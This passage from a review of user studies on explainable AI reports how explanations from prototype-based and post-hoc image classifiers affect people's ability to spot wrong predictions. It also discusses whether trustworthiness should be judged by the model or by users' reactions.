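These experiments are several years old, but newer evidence is not much more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with both AI predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people with predictions alone. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 points.

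Even this estimate may be too high. The improvement was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall improvement was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Explanations that show similar examples, the type closest to prototype explanations, had no significant effect.

Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so self-explaining classifiers might do better. Haag also measured only the accuracy of people's final decisions, and the average effect on accuracy can be small even when reliance changes a lot. For example, if explanations lead people to adopt five more correct predictions and five more wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same.

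In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) looked at accurate and inaccurate outputs separately. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position, using the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts of how five features, such as English skills, had affected each score.

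The researchers designed the charts so that a careful reader could use them to find mistakes in the scores. For example, one chart showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV said they were fluent. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference to how closely people followed the scores. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts followed the scores more closely than people who didn't. The explanations therefore made people's reliance on the scores less appropriate.

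*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations on 474 people, who corrected text or looked for the shortest path through a network. The results suggest that such explanations can help when people rely too much on AI, perhaps because people have to do some of the thinking themselves.

### Prototype explanations in front of users

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 people each. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, it included BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that draws relevance maps for ordinary networks.

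In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species' names to make people rely on the explanations. The last column below covers only photographs that the classifier had identified correctly.

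| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that people believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. ProtoPNet's explanations were the most useful for judging a single prediction, but the post-hoc maps were the most useful for choosing among four predictions. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to simplify the explanations in different ways. With ProtoTree, for instance, people made the last two decisions in the tree themselves.

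Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 birds and people believe its predictions at the rates in the table for ProtoPNet. They would accept about 59 correct predictions and 11 wrong ones, and reject 21 correct predictions and 9 wrong ones. About 70% of the predictions they rejected would be right. They would judge 68 predictions correctly, compared with 80 if they had ignored the explanations and accepted every prediction.

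The participants were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might do better. But they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so a failure to understand decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor result. Comparing the pictures may have been harder. Participants' ratings of how similar the pictures were had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

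People still wanted explanations. Across the studies, participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Many self-explaining classifiers are less accurate than models without explanations by a smaller margin than that, so these users would accept the loss of accuracy. But the explanations did little to help them spot wrong predictions.

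### Do people see the similarity?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize HIVE for testing only two prototype models on one dataset, asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, and hiding the models' similarity scores. They also object to marking the matching regions with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the prototype didn't respond to. They instead outlined the strongest matches, and tested six prototype models on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

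Participants judged whether a prototype showed a sensible part of the subject, whether it resembled the region it had matched, and which class the model had chosen.

| Model | Prototype was sensible | Prototype resembled its match | People guessed the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
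| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |

TesNet's prototypes nearly always looked sensible, but fewer than half resembled the regions they had matched. A user who checked only the pictures of the prototypes would miss these poor matches.

A classifier can be accurate without close matches, because it only needs each photograph to be nearer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. It will correctly label a photograph of a fox at distance 5 from the fox prototype and 9 from the wolf prototype, even if the photograph looks little like either. With only one prototype for each of seven classes, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs, although its matches looked very dissimilar.

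The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they seem. People saw ten prototypes, each with a class number and a relative similarity score, so they could guess the model's choice by comparing the numbers without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Ten were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The test also can't measure simulatability gain, because it had no comparison group that saw no explanations.

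It also doesn't show whether people can spot mistakes. Someone may fully understand that the model chose class 3 because most of the prototypes belonged to class 3, and still not know whether class 3 is right.

### How a false explanation wins trust

Users can't see a classifier's calculations, so they judge its explanation mainly by whether it fits what they already believe. If an X-ray classifier relies on lettering in the image but its explanation points to the lungs, a doctor would trust it more even though it is no more reliable.

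Even a poor reason may persuade people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others. People were more likely to agree to a request when it came with a reason, and a meaningless reason worked almost as well as a real one. When the request was more demanding, people paid attention and the quality of the reason mattered.

The experiment with job applicants is a modern example. People who saw the charts agreed more strongly that they understood how the algorithm worked, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for the others. But the researchers had set both the scores and the charts, so the charts couldn't have shown how any real algorithm worked.

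The random words in the tweet experiment instead reduced reported trust in the 76% classifier. This doesn't show that people can detect unfaithful explanations, because random words also look like nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept explanations that look sensible but are unfaithful.

### Should users' reactions count?

The disagreement over whether trustworthiness depends on users is partly about what the word means. Hunsicker and colleagues, who are psychologists, use "trustworthiness" to mean a user's impression of a system, such as how competent it seems. In the 2022 definition of self-explaining classifiers, the word refers to properties of the model.

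There are good reasons to judge a classifier's trustworthiness by the model and not by people's reactions to it. If reactions counted, a classifier could become more trustworthy just by having more gullible users. In the apartment experiments, a note about unusual apartments helped people correct a clear model's mistakes, but the model hadn't changed. A definition based on reactions would also rate a convincing false explanation above an awkward true one.

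Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that people's behavior, not designers' intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. Nobody can use ProtoPNet's full list of 2,000 scores to judge a bird photograph, even if the list is faithful. A user who can't use an explanation can judge the model only by its track record, as with a black box.

Each side is right about a different property. Faithfulness is about the model, so researchers have to test it on the model, and user satisfaction cannot replace that test. Transparency depends partly on what people can see and follow, so a claim that a classifier is transparent needs evidence from the people who will use it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would involve real users or experts, such as ornithologists choosing between classifiers for their own work. Their participants, like those of Davoodi and colleagues, were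 online workers.
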